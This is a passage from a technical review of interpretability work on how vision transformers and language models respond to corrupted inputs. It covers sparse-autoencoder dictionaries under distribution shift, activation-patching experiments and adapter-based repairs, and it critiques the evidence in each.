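The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. For example, a dictionary might describe an image patch using one direction for fur and another for a curved edge, while thousands of others are inactive.

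Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, used sparse autoencoders to study what changes in a network when it learns to cope with blur. Despite the title, they trained on ordinary corruptions rather than adversarial examples. Fine-tuning a ViT-B/16 on 10,000 blurred images raised its accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. Training on either blur or noise hardly affected accuracy on the other.

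They then trained autoencoders on the second-to-last layer of the original and the retrained network. For each network, they computed the cosine similarity between the sparse features of clean patches and those of the same patches after blurring. The distributions of similarities were nearly identical, so blurring seemed to shift the sparse features about as much in both networks. Because the retrained network still made far fewer errors, Gao and colleagues suggest that the improvement may not come from fundamental changes in the features.

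If so, the network may have learned to use the patches differently. Gao and colleagues applied the classification head to the class token at earlier layers and found that the correct class emerged at an earlier layer in the retrained network than in the original. Blur also spread the original network's attention over more of the image in the later layers, and retraining reduced this effect. These findings are consistent with a change in how the class token gathers information from the patches, but Gao and colleagues did not intervene on the network to test that explanation.

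The similarity result counts all patches equally, including those that show only background, while the classification head uses the class token. A few directions that matter for the class could have become more stable without visibly changing the distribution. The autoencoders may also have missed some changes because their reconstructions are only approximate. The experiment did not remove or restore any sparse feature, so it cannot show which ones cause errors.

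Gao and colleagues trained their autoencoders on a mixture of clean and corrupted pictures. A dictionary trained only on clean pictures may not suit distorted activations. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyse this risk in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* and test it on language models. They compare the $r$ directions that account for most of the squared length of the activations with the $r$ main directions of the dictionary. If the input distribution changes, the activations may lie mostly along directions that the dictionary represents poorly.

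Let $G$ be the distance between the two sets of directions, measured as the Frobenius norm of the difference between their projection matrices. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ be the mean squared lengths of the shifted activations along their own principal directions. Lim and colleagues prove that the outdated directions lose more of the activations than the best $r$ directions would, by an amount between

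$$\frac{\lambda_r - \lambda_{r+1}}{2}\,G^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\,G^2$$

In the four-point example, the clean embeddings have a mean squared length of 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, so a dictionary with a single direction would use the first and capture 90% of the total. The upward shift raises the second figure to 17, so the old dictionary captures only 9 of 26 units, or 35%. It loses 17, whereas the best single direction would lose 9. Here $G^2 = 2$, and both bounds equal the difference between these losses, 8.

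The example also shows that the cause of an error can still be visible when the reconstruction is poor. The head uses only the first coordinate, which the old dictionary still represents perfectly. Subtracting the new mean from the activations would remove the whole mismatch, so part of the dictionary's apparent failure may just be the shared shift.

Lim and colleagues' remedy, which needs no labels, is to rotate the dictionary towards the directions that the shifted activations use and then refit it. In their tests on language models, the adapted dictionaries were at least as good at identifying features that affected the output as dictionaries retrained on the shifted data. The encoder stays the same, so each input activates the same features as before, but Lim and colleagues warn that those features may not keep their meaning.

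### Restoring layers in language models

Labiosa and colleagues compared where activations move most with where restoring them helps most. They gave language models school arithmetic problems with six kinds of error, including typos, wrongly scanned letters and words replaced by homophones, and computed the cosine divergence at every layer.

In two of the five main models, Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the divergence was large in the earliest layers and then partly faded. In the other three, it started small and grew towards the output. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models had relatively more divergence in their deep layers. The ratio of divergence in the deepest third of the layers to that in the shallowest third was 1.59 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 2.90 at 7 billion and 4.10 at 14 billion.

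For activation patching, Labiosa and colleagues selected problems that a model solved in the clean version but not in the altered one. They then did the following:

1. Run the model on the altered text, but replace the activations of one layer with those from the clean run.
2. Record the share of the failed problems that the model now solves.
3. Repeat for every layer.
4. As a ceiling, replace the activations of all the layers at once. As a floor, insert random noise instead of clean activations.

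The ceiling should be close to 100%, because the model then works with clean activations throughout. If it is much lower, something is wrong with the procedure. For example, a misspelt word may split into a different number of tokens, so the clean and altered activations no longer line up. Labiosa and colleagues therefore treated a model's results as confirmed only if the ceiling reached 80%.

| Model | Share of initial divergence gone by the last layer (%) | Failures repaired with all layers restored (%) |
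|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 34–60 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21–51 | 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0–5 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0–5 | at most 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0–5 | 67 |

(In the last three models, 35–40% of the divergence did fade when the altered words sounded like the originals.)

Only Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B passed. Restoring a single layer helped most in layers 1 to 8 of Phi-3.5 and in layer 1 of Llama-3-8B. In both models, restoration generally helped least in the layers where activations diverged most, with a rank correlation between divergence and benefit of −0.72 to −0.88 across layers.

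This evidence is weaker than the correlations make it appear. Neighbouring layers have similar values, so Labiosa and colleagues estimate that the dozens of layers amount to only three to five independent observations. Even with five, a perfect ordering in either direction would arise by chance once in 60 trials, so their reported p-value of less than 0.001 is hard to accept as it stands. The patching results also rest on only 50 problems for Phi-3.5 and 100 for Llama-3-8B. Gemma-2-9B had a correlation of 0.39 but failed the 80% test.

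Part of the pattern may come from the procedure. When a language model writes out its working, each new word draws on stored activations of the question from every layer. Restoring the question's activations at layer 20 leaves the stored activations from earlier layers distorted, while restoring them at layer 1 leaves almost none distorted. Restoring early layers could therefore show the greatest benefit regardless of where the damage arose. In Llama-3-8B, where divergence grows with depth, this would produce a negative correlation. Phi-3.5 is harder to explain this way because its divergence falls overall, but its correlation could still be negative if the early spike is very brief and divergence is already low in layers 1 to 8.

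The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 passed the test with a ceiling of 85%. Restoring the clean activations at one layer repaired 73% of failures on average when the layer was in the first third of the network, 71% in the middle third and 42% in the last. But inserting random noise also repaired 20.5%, so some of these recoveries would probably have happened without the clean activations.

These results provide little evidence about image classifiers, which usually answer in a single pass and have no growing text to draw on. An equivalent test would restore the same share of channels or patches in each layer and compare the gain with the displacement there. Borkar and Karam did the restoration part of such a test on two older networks. They also found the largest gains in early layers, but they did not compare those gains with the displacement.

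### When a learned repair does harm

Labiosa and colleagues also tried to repair the damage with adapters, small sets of trainable weights that they added to a few neighbouring layers while keeping the rest of the model fixed. They trained the adapters on altered arithmetic problems with correct solutions. The table shows how much accuracy on altered problems changed, in percentage points, for the three models whose results they considered interpretable.

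| Position of the adapters | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| Layers 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| Early middle | −5.3 | −7.8 | not trained |
| Middle | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| Late middle | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Deepest | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Adapters in the early layers, where restoration had helped most, lowered accuracy. Labiosa and colleagues attribute this to an adapter having to learn one adjustment for all inputs, whereas patching supplies the exact clean activations for each problem. They add that every layer after the adapter then receives activations it did not encounter in its original training. In support, they found that early adapters changed the later activations for clean text more than deep adapters did.

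The table only partly supports the claim that the layers identified by patching are the worst places for adapters. In Phi-3.5, patching identified layers 1 to 8, but adapters there did much less harm than those in the early middle layers. The advice to prefer the deepest layers has better support, although the gains there were close to zero.

DeepCorrect had the opposite result. Its correction units worked well in early layers and slightly raised AlexNet's accuracy on clean pictures. The training data may explain some of the difference, since the correction units learned from both clean and distorted pictures, whereas the adapters learned only from altered problems. The task probably matters too, because a small disturbance can affect every later step of a long written solution. The adapters did much less harm on multiple-choice questions, where the largest reliable loss was 1.8 points. These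 questions need only a short answer, as image classification does, so they are the closer comparison.
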